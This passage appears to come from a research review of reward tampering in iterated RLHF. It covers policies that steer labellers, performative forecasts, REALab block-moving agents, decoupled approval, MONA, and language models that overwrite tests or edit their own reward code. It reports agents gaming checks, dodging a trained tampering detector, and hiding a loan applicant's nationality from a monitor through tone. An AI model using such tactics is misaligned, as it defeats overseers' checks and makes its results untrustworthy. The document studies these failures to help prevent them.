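The lookahead version is a fairer test because it used no oracle preferences to select replies. It correctly predicted whether the reward model was overrating or underrating a reply about 93 per cent of the time. But its lead over ordinary training was small, and nearly half the comparisons were ties. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, which checks only whether lookahead is better. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.057, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. They ran the experiment on a laptop with a single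 training seed and call it a proof of concept.

### When the policy can move the labels

Foresight helped in all these tests because the policy could choose which replies received labels but couldn't change the label a given reply would receive. With the crudest reward model, the effective reward equals true quality. The same is true of any reward model whose scores are a weighted sum of features plus a freely adjustable constant, if developers fit it by squared error without a penalty on its parameters. The best fit then has an average error of zero on the policy's replies, so their average score after retraining equals their average true quality. The policy can therefore raise that score only by raising the true quality of its replies on average.

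Under Armstrong and colleagues' definition, such a process is still riggable, because the scores that a limited reward model learns depend on which replies the policy writes. The agent rigs it by writing better replies, and this is harmless because the labels come from a fixed standard.

In the next example, the policy can change that standard. The set-up is the same two-answer loop, except that labellers rate each answer separately. Honest answers always get 0, and manipulative answers get −3 + 6q, where q is still the manipulative share of recent answers. Ordinary training behaves as before, with stable values of q at 7 and 93 per cent.

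A foresighted policy maximises

F(q) = q × (−3 + 6q) − KL

An increase in q now has two benefits. It produces more answers that earn the current rating, and it raises the rating of every manipulative answer. Differentiating the first term of F gives the manipulative answer's effective lead:

−3 + 6q + 6q

The first two terms are the ordinary lead, and the last 6q is the steering term.

| Manipulative share | Ordinary lead | Steering term | Effective lead |
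|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | −2.58 | +0.42 | −2.16 |
| 50% | 0 | +3.00 | +3.00 |
| 93% | +2.58 | +5.58 | +8.16 |

When the share is 7 per cent, the steering term is small but large enough to move the policy out of its mostly honest state. The share rises to 10 per cent in the next round and nearly 90 per cent after five. It eventually settles at 99.99 per cent from any starting point, so looking ahead has removed the honest equilibrium.

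The steering term favours whatever makes labellers easier to please, which need not be manipulation. Suppose instead that manipulative answers always get 0 and honest ones get 3 − 6q, so that exposure makes labellers harsher towards honest answers. The gap between the ratings is the same as before, and ordinary training gives the same result. But a foresighted policy now loses reward when it makes labellers rate honest answers lower, and it ends up manipulating only 0.01 per cent of the time. Pairwise comparisons reveal only the gap, so if developers train on them, the direction of steering could depend on where they set the zero point of the scores.

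The practical versions of FPO would behave differently from this ideal policy. If developers used the influenced ratings as U, the relaxed correction would be zero, because the reward model already fits those ratings, and the loop could still get stuck at 93 per cent. If U came from an outside check, the correction would penalise manipulation, but developers would need exactly the information that is hidden from them in a tampering equilibrium.

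Lookahead FPO could make matters worse, because it treats a rising score as a sign that the reward model has underrated the reply. In the run that starts at 60 per cent, the manipulative answer's rating rises from 0.60 to 0.87 after one round because labellers are getting used to it. Adding that increase to its score makes the next manipulative share 76 per cent instead of 71. In a run that starts at 40 per cent, the same correction would speed up the move towards honesty.

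### Forecasts that affect what they predict

Research on forecasting has reached almost the opposite recommendation to that of Gauthier and colleagues. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

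f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

An honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. Here the honest forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent.

Suppose the AI's score is 1 − (p − outcome)², where p is its forecast and the outcome is 1 if the bank run happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is a strictly proper scoring rule: a forecaster with no influence on the event gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. That guarantee fails when the forecast influences the event. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent each earn 0.91 on average. Announcing that a bank run is certain makes its actual probability 94.6 per cent and earns 0.946 on average, the highest score available, even though the forecast is false.

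*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* compares a forecaster to a trader who holds securities that pay out if an event happens. The trader may buy more at a loss if the purchase makes the event more likely, because the securities already held then gain value. Similarly, the forecaster gives up some accuracy to make the outcome more favourable to its score. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds a related trade-off over a series of predictions, where the best strategy increases squared error to reduce uncertainty in future data.

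Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in every case. Even when there is only one honest forecast, another forecast can score higher. For events with two outcomes, a rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired if the forecast's influence is limited. But such a rule must penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.

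Another solution is to change how the forecaster learns. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider training with a stop-gradient, which treats some quantity as constant when calculating how to change a model. The forecaster moves p towards f(p) but is not rewarded for changing f(p). It can settle only at a fixed point, the forecasting counterpart of a performatively stable model. If the newspaper's AI repeatedly replaces its forecast with the resulting probability, it ends at 10 per cent if it starts below 60 per cent, and at 90 per cent if it starts above.

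Ordinary iterated RLHF has a stop-gradient of this kind between the policy and the next reward model, and exact FPO would remove it. Treutlein and Hudson note that when the forecaster moves first and the world responds, as in the leader-follower game, the forecaster chooses the forecast that maximises its score, which may not be an honest one. Removing the stop-gradient helps when labels track a fixed standard that the reward model represents badly, but keeping it is safer when the policy can change the standard.

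But keeping it doesn't ensure a good result. A forecast of 90 per cent is honest, but the bank still probably fails. The two-answer loop also reaches its tampering equilibrium without credit for steering. Treutlein and Hudson recommend stop-gradients mainly where there is a single safe fixed point, or where most fixed points are likely to be safe.

### How short-sighted training can reward foresight

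Developers may also remove a stop-gradient by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that could improve their results by changing their future data, but whose training algorithm was meant to ignore that possibility. The paper calls the incentive to change this data "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

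One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating earns 1 more in the next. An agent that cares only about its current reward should therefore defect. Cooperation represents any action that lowers performance now to make conditions easier later, such as changing users' tastes.

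Agents trained by a simple short-sighted algorithm almost always defected. Adding population-based training with large populations often led the agents to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward. This method runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated on the move before each selection were in a better position, so selection favoured those inclined to cooperate.

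Even without this selection, a Q-learning agent set to ignore all future reward still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly observed cooperation after cooperation, which pays 0, and defection after defection, which pays −0.5. Its estimates therefore mixed the effect of the current move with the effect of the previous one.

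Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit their influence on users. Because the researchers built this influence into the simulation, the result shows that the choice of algorithm can amplify it but doesn't measure how strong it is on real platforms.

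A remedy called context swapping rotates learners among several copies of the environment. A cooperating learner then improves conditions for the next learner, so it gains no advantage in the selection. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most of the simple tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

Iterated RLHF could acquire a similar outer loop. Suppose a company runs several versions of the whole process, each with its own users, and after a few months keeps the version with the highest ratings. If one version has made its users easier to please, the company may keep it because of the higher ratings that result. Treutlein and Hudson give a similar warning about searching for training settings by comparing each candidate's total score across an episode.

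## Experiments in which the agent can alter the feedback mechanism

In most simulated training environments, an agent can't tamper with its reward even if it would gain by doing so, because the reward arrives through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. REALab, a platform that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind, removes that channel. Feedback reaches the agent only through objects in the simulated world, which the agent can push, carry or throw.

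### Feedback as an object

The mathematical version is the Corrupt Feedback MDP, an extension of the Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action and may also send a query, such as a possible action for a supervisor to rate. The supervisor answers with true feedback, but the agent receives

observed feedback = c(next state, query, true feedback)

where c is the corruption function. If c returns the true feedback unchanged, the feedback is secure, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the agent's action can lead to a state in which the feedback arrives distorted. The agent's designers choose what kind of feedback the supervisor gives, but the world determines c. A separate true reward function measures how well the agent does the intended task, and the agent doesn't normally see it.

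REALab stores feedback in registers, usually pairs of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The supervisor writes a number by placing the offset block at the corresponding distance from the base block's original position. If the agent moves the offset block, the reading is wrong until the supervisor next writes to the register. If the agent drags the base block 20 units in the direction that raises the reading, every later reading is 20 too high. Kumar and colleagues compare the temporary corruption to a distorted report from a user, and the permanent corruption to a change in the user's preferences.

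*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) measured how often agents tampered. In the main task, agents collected apples in a 3D room. Small apples were worth 1. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if any reading was wrong by more than 10.

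| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving blocks, so its 6 per cent is probably the rate of accidental disturbance. Kumar and colleagues also describe an agent that learned by copying demonstrations. It left the registers alone but did somewhat worse at the task than its demonstrator.

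The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. It caught every unseen episode in which a standard agent tampered. Uesato and colleagues then used it in training, subtracting a penalty from the reward for suspected tampering and ending the episode when the detector's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50 per cent. The agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. In 46 per cent of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector. A detector that is accurate on past tampering can therefore fail once a policy trains against it.

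### Scoring one action while taking another

The approval agents in the table learn from a supervisor's rating of each action. The rating includes long-term consequences, so the agent only has to pick the highest-rated action at each step. In these experiments, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the task with secure rewards. It had no information about tampering and didn't penalize it.

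An ordinary approval agent takes an action and then reads the rating of that same action. If the action was to push a register block, the push distorts its own rating. Decoupled approval breaks this connection in four steps:

1. The agent samples an action from its policy. It also samples a query, a second action, independently from the same policy.
2. It carries out the action but not the query.
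3. The supervisor rates the query, and the agent reads the rating from the register, including any distortion that the action caused.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely, depending on the reading.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to pick an apple, which has an approval of 1, or to push a block, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the register holds. An ordinary approval agent receives a rating of 1 for picking the apple and 10 for pushing the block, so it learns to push. With decoupling, half of all ratings are 10 too high, whichever action the supervisor is rating. The average rating is therefore 6 for the apple and 5 for the push. The difference is still 1, as it is in the true approvals, so the agent learns to pick the apple.

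The general proof for policy gradients is short. Let k be the query, δ(s, k) its true approval in state s, and C the distortion. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + C) × ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[C] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

Here ∇log π(k | s) is the change in the policy's parameters that would make k more likely. The distortion depends on the action, and the agent chose the query independently, so the average of the distortion times this gradient equals the product of their averages. The average gradient is zero because the query probabilities must sum to one, so the policy can't make every query more likely at once. This leaves only the true approval in the average update. Single updates are still noisy, since a large distortion reinforces whatever query coincides with it, but these errors cancel on average.

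The Q-learning version needs an extra correction because it updates its estimates more often for queries it makes more often. Without that correction, tampering rose from 12 to 19 per cent. Uesato and colleagues prove that the corrected version converges to the policy with the highest approval if the agent stores its estimates in a table. In the experiment, the corrected version still tampered more than the policy-gradient version, which they suggest may be because it used a neural network instead of a table.

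Both proofs assume that the distortion adds the same amount to every query's rating. Decoupling cancels the effect if reading a flattering reply puts labellers in a good mood and they rate everything higher, but it doesn't help if the reply makes them like flattery more, because flattering queries then get better ratings than honest ones. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. The two-answer loop also violates the assumption, since exposure to manipulative answers raises the rating of those answers in particular, so decoupling would leave the loop's stable states at 7 and 93 per cent.

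The guarantee also depends on accurate approval. Supervisors may find decoupled queries harder to judge because they have to imagine the results of actions the agent did not take. The simulated supervisor could judge these queries over roughly 100 million training steps, far more than people could rate.

Even without decoupling, the approval agents tampered much less than the standard agent. They moved a register if they came across one on the way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for one. An agent that maximises each step's rating separately gains nothing by walking towards a future opportunity to tamper.

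### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this short-sightedness into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the two kinds of training maximise

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer approves actions by predicting how useful they will be, without seeing what they lead to. A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer when the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram like those of Everitt and Hutter to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the present ones, including by misleading the overseer about the current step.

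MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, a broad term that includes tampering. In such a hack, the agent must take at least two steps to get the high reward. The researchers tested MONA in three settings.

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then earned reward for writing code that passed them, so it helped set the standard for its own work. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. For example, if the task is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, a program that always returns "True" will pass ten tests whose correct answers are all "True".

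MONA used the same scores but gave the test-writing step no credit for the reward that the code later earned. Over ten training runs, its measured reward was lower than under ordinary training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The set-up was artificial in an important way, because Gemini was already good at such problems and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

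The second setting tested whether the agent would learn to evade a monitor. The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training produced an agent that almost never mentioned nationality but still scored higher than was possible without using it. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, writing a more doubtful summary for an English applicant than for a Welsh one with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA was unaffected by that change and scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

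The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point, and the episode ends when the camera sees this. An agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original project's published data for agents with neural-network policies. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the intended task in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

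MONA's drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies if the overseer can't see their value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably have marked it down. The first two experiments don't measure this loss well, since the reward lost under MONA came from trivial tests and forbidden information. In the grid world, when the researchers made the overseer's forecasts noisy enough, the agent needed to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but when it looked too far ahead, it blocked the camera again. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they consider monitoring sufficient.

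The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to slant its summaries, and the slant influenced the frozen copy's decisions.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid world with a learned one, which is closer to what developers would have. Two classifiers estimated the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agent had barely learned to push one box into a hole and may not have learned to block a camera either, so the absence of hacking is weak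 evidence that learned approval is safe.

MONA can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a flattering reply that a labeller prefers to an honest one. It wouldn't stop the two-answer loop either, in which each answer earns its reward immediately and the policy gets no credit for its effect on later rounds.

### Language models that edit their own reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) is the best-known early experiment on reward tampering by language models. Researchers trained a model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first task rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward, a situation it had not been trained in.

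The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 per cent), and in seven of those it also altered a file to hide the change. A comparison model that had not been trained on these tasks never attempted to edit its reward in 100,000 trials, where the same rate would have produced about 137 edits. The cheating had therefore generalised to reward tampering, though only rarely. Adding ordinary harmlessness training made no significant difference. Training the model not to be sycophantic reduced the tampering substantially, but it still happened more often than in the comparison model.

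The researchers made tampering easier to find by telling the model it was in training and giving it a private space for reasoning. Anthropic therefore made no claim about how often the models of the time would tamper in realistic use. Since tampering never earned the model any reward during training, the experiment also couldn't show what happens when it does.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems from LeetCode. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt did not suggest it.

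The same pattern appeared in five runs with each model:

- **Steps 0 to 10.** The models often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained real checks, which the models' own solutions failed.
- **Steps 10 to 25.** The models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **From about step 25.** They returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with statements that simply printed a message. This always passed, and it soon dominated.

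Wu and Tang describe the first stage as failed hacking. It could also have been ordinary test-writing, since a test that the model's own solution fails is a poor way to cheat. In that case, the models would have come across tampering while exploring, and training would then have reinforced it, as Turner's account of reward would predict.

Whether and when the models went back to tampering depended on how much reward they earned from honest work. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding real solutions and never went back to rewriting tests, but the weaker Llama model did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models went back sooner. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other models, which began cheating as their true performance levelled off or fell. That timing is weaker evidence, because cheating can itself cause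 performance to fall.

After training, Wu and Tang measured how often each model hacked the tests when it could edit them, and how many problems it solved when it couldn't.

| Model | Training | Hack rate with editable tests | Problems solved with protected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Protected tests | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Editable tests | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Editable tests, with penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% |
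| Llama-3.2-3B | Protected tests | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Editable tests | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Editable tests, with penalty | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The models trained with protected tests seldom tampered when they got the opportunity. Tampering rates neared 100 per cent only when training rewarded the edit hundreds of times. The contrast with Anthropic's 0.14 per cent therefore doesn't mean that these models had a stronger tendency to tamper.

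The penalty in the table relies on the models' internal activations. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of non-programming sentences, one describing an illegitimate shortcut and the other honest effort, and used the average difference between the activations they produced to define a "shortcut" direction. The further a model's activations lay in that direction, the less credit it got for a high reward. Having another language model judge cheating worked nearly as well, with hack rates of 31.6 and 23.6 per cent. Wu and Tang point out that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening on the basis of a model's activations.

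According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers ran the model's code changes in a separate environment so that it couldn't carry alterations over to the program that checked them. They also removed project history that might reveal the answer, and gave no reward to solutions that another model identified as successful hacks.

Even when an agent can't alter its tests, ordinary reward hacking remains possible because a program can exploit gaps in them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained a language model to have a particular character, in one version by grounding its rules in values. They then trained it on programming tasks that it could hack, and it still learned to hack them.

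Tampering has also occurred outside experiments designed to elicit it. According to OpenAI, some of its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own computers in July 2026. This incident shows interference with scoring but not a retraining loop.

### Changes that don't outlast the episode

In most of these experiments, the agent can alter its reward during an episode, but the next episode starts with the original reward. In REALab, even a base block that the agent has dragged across the room is back in place when the next episode starts. The tests that Gemini wrote for one problem did not affect how the researchers scored the next. Wu and Tang's models had to overwrite the test function again in each attempt. None of the experiments fitted a new reward model to the altered feedback.

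Wu and Tang's models settled into rewriting the tests, and further training maintained this behaviour because it kept earning full marks. But Wu and Tang still had the original tests, which showed that Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems. At a tampering equilibrium, the labellers' judgement serves as the test, and developers have no original copy of it to restore.

In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) treat a learned reward as an imperfect sensor that can fail in two ways. It can go out of date as people's preferences drift, or a policy can exploit it. They cite Wu and Tang's study for the second failure. A tampering equilibrium combines the two, because the policy causes the drift and then benefits from it. An experiment on this combination has to keep the feedback the policy influenced, train the next reward model on it, and then train the policy again.

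## Experiments in which a language model writes its reward model's training data

Hahm and colleagues followed those three steps with a language model and had a labeller rank its replies. The labeller's standards stayed fixed, so the language model could influence the reward model only through its replies.

That influence depends on a correlation, as with the travel assistant whose well-researched itineraries all included the same hotel chain. A reward model can predict labellers' choices from good research, the hotel chain or both. If it uses both, training the assistant against it makes both more common.

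### A model whose good answers mention AI

To build such a policy, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, to imitate two kinds of reply that OpenAI models had written on request. One kind was accurate and safe, and used the word "AI" in nearly every sentence. The other left the word out and told the user to do something harmful, without any warning. To imitate a hidden vulnerability, the researchers also trained the policy to use "AI" mainly when a prompt contained "can you". After training, 42.4 per cent of its replies to such prompts contained "AI", compared with 11.8 per cent for other prompts.

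The policy then wrote four replies to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best of each four became the chosen reply in a pair and the worst became the rejected one. To check whether people would judge similarly, the researchers asked 20 crowdworkers to pick the best and worst replies to 50 prompts each.

| Which reply contained "AI" | GPT-4.1's choices | People's choices |
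|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

Picking the best of four replies strengthened the pattern. About 19 per cent of the policy's replies contained the keyword, compared with 44 per cent of the chosen ones, because only one of the four had to contain it.

The reward model learned a preference that its labeller, GPT-4.1, didn't have. The researchers wrote pairs of replies that differed only in whether they included the keyword "AI". GPT-4.1 preferred the version without it in 79.4 per cent of pairs, while the reward model scored the version with it higher in 76.9 per cent.

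The researchers then optimised the policy in three ways. The share of replies containing the keyword rose from 19.4 to 100 per cent under PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It also reached 100 per cent under DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20 to 60 per cent. With all three methods, GPT-4.1 increasingly preferred the new replies to the original policy's, so developers who watched only that measure would have seen steady improvement.

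The same procedure worked with nine less innocent biases. Three were propaganda (sexism, populism and militarism), three promoted brands (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike), and three were goals useful for pursuing almost any other goal (preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning, in the case of an AI). For each bias, the chosen reply alone showed it in 32 to 43 per cent of pairs, and the rejected reply alone showed it in at most 1.5 per cent. Best-of-N sampling amplified all nine, though the researchers didn't test them with PPO or DPO.

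The replies without the bias were often dangerous, so these results don't mean that labellers approve of propaganda. A labeller can prefer a safe answer with a sexist remark to a harmful answer that has no such remark without endorsing the remark. The gap in quality between the replies was also much wider than developers would normally see between two replies from the same chatbot.

### A biased reward model or a biased policy

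The keyword could have spread because the reward model had learned to reward it, or because the policy's better replies contained it anyway. Hahm and colleagues tested these causes separately, using outside reward models that had not been trained on the policy's data and "clean" policies whose use of the keyword was unrelated to the quality of their replies.

| Does the policy link quality to the keyword? | Reward model | Share of replies with the keyword |
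|---|---|---|
| Yes | Trained on the policy's own comparisons | 20% to 60% (best-of-16) |
| Yes | Four outside models | Rose as N increased |
| No | Trained on the linked policy's comparisons | 10.0% to 21.4% in one model, 11.0% to 15.0% in another (PPO) |
| No | One of the outside models | 15.6% to 13.4% in one model, 17.6% to 14.8% in the other (best-of-4 to best-of-16) |

Either cause can spread the keyword alone. But the rise from 11 to 15 per cent is small, and ordinary training might also change how often a model mentions AI.

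The outside reward models give the more surprising result, because all four usually scored the version without "AI" higher in matched pairs. A formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explains how they could still amplify it. Let p be the share of a policy's replies that have some trait. Let M₁ be the average of e^(score/β) among replies with the trait, and M₀ the average among those without it. After exact training with a KL penalty of weight β,

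change in the trait's share = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

If a fifth of replies have the trait, M₁ is 4 and M₀ is 1, the share rises by 0.3, to one half. M₁ and M₀ are averages over the replies that the policy writes, which may differ in many ways besides the trait. Similarly, under best-of-N sampling, a trait spreads if it is common among the highest-scoring replies. Skywork-Reward, one of the outside models, scored the "AI" version higher in only 24 per cent of matched pairs. But on its scores, the policy's replies with the keyword averaged −6.3 and those without it −37.4, because the replies without it were much worse. Choosing the highest-scoring reply therefore usually meant choosing one with the keyword.

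The link between quality and the keyword need not be strong. When replies with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, going from one sample to 16 raised the keyword's share from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent. The share didn't rise when the two kinds of reply were about equally good. The trigger phrase wasn't necessary either. With a policy that linked quality and the keyword on all prompts, the share rose from 45.4 per cent with one sample to 97.2 per cent with 16.

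A small share of tampered data may also be enough to produce this amplification. The researchers took an ordinary preference dataset and added pairs in which only the chosen reply had the keyword. When these pairs made up 5 per cent of the data, best-of-N sampling amplified the keyword about as much as it had with the original tampered dataset.

Filtering out such pairs may not be enough, because preference labels can carry a trait that doesn't show in the replies. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had one copy of a language model write sequences of numbers. A second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as judge. For each prompt, the researchers chose the sequence that this instruction made most likely relative to a neutral instruction, and rejected the one it made least likely. Training on these pairs made the first copy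 more inclined to name that animal as its favourite, and reversing the choices made it less inclined. A second round of training sometimes strengthened the effect. The effect was weak for pandas. It may also be smaller in ordinary RLHF, where labellers normally give verdicts instead of the exact probabilities this judge supplied.

### Whether such links arise on their own

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces links like the one they planted. In other experiments, unwanted traits earned high rewards without anyone planting them, though for different reasons.

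Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made a policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

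Here the reward model may favour agreement because the labellers are biased towards it, whereas Hahm and colleagues' labeller disliked the trait that spread. The replies were also written under instructions to agree or disagree, so the result doesn't show how closely agreement correlates with quality in a policy's normal output.

A keyword has also spread without anyone planting it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to people's preferences. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The stories' score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and finished at 54.8, while the score the reward model gave them kept rising. When the researchers trained a model to reply to counselling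 patients, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent.

This was ordinary reward hacking, since the reward model was frozen and had learned from stories that the policy didn't write. The hacking could still distort a later round if developers collected their next comparisons from this policy. Almost every pair would consist of two stories containing "galactic", so labellers would have little chance to show whether they wanted the word.

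### Attempts to remove the keyword

Hahm and colleagues first tried three reward models that other researchers had designed to resist misleading patterns. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. InfoRM is meant to discard information that doesn't help predict labellers' choices. RRM adds training pairs whose rejected reply was a good answer to a different prompt. The win rates below compare each trained policy with the original, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

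| Reward model | Matched pairs in which it scored the "AI" version higher | Highest share of replies with the keyword under PPO | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | Above 90% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

InfoRM and RRM slowed the spread but also lost much of the improvement in quality. Under best-of-N sampling, all three amplified the keyword about equally. This isn't surprising, because the keyword predicts the labeller's choice so well in this dataset. A method that keeps predictive information will tend to keep the keyword, and averaging several models doesn't remove an error they share.

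Other approaches ask labellers for more than which option they prefer. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) attaches reasons to comparisons in simulated robot tasks, so that the reward model can ignore features the reasons don't support. Giving ordinary methods more comparisons without reasons mostly reinforced their reliance on misleading features. However, collecting a reason for every pair can be expensive. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on pairs of replies that labellers judge equally good. If the two replies differ in a keyword, the tie is evidence that the keyword shouldn't affect the score.

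Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by checking whether the policy wrote two distinct kinds of reply. They generated 512 replies to each of 200 prompts and recorded another model's internal representation of each reply. They used half of the replies to find the direction in these representations that best separated high-scoring from low-scoring replies, then tested whether the other half formed more than one cluster along that direction.

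The test flagged 50 prompts for the tampering policy and two for an ordinary model. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the trigger, "can you", but the test missed 44 per cent of the prompts that contained it. The researchers report a false-positive rate of 56 per cent, but their other figures suggest that this is the share of flagged prompts that lacked the trigger. If so, the test wrongly flagged about one in six prompts without the trigger. Some of these false positives probably reflect ordinary differences between good and bad replies.

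### Five rounds of retraining

The last remedy was iterated RLHF. After each round, the researchers had the best-performing version of the policy write four replies to each of 2,560 new prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked these replies, and the researchers added the resulting pairs to all the earlier ones. They then trained a new reward model on the combined data and used it to restart training from the original policy.

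The keyword spread in the second and third rounds much as it had in the first, then more slowly in the fourth and far less in the fifth. The pairs available to the reward model had changed as follows.

| Which reply contained "AI" | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 41.21% | 28.52% | 22.48% | 18.32% | 16.88% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
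| Both | 3.12% | 34.38% | 49.69% | 59.41% | 64.52% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 37.03% | 27.77% | 22.22% | 18.56% |

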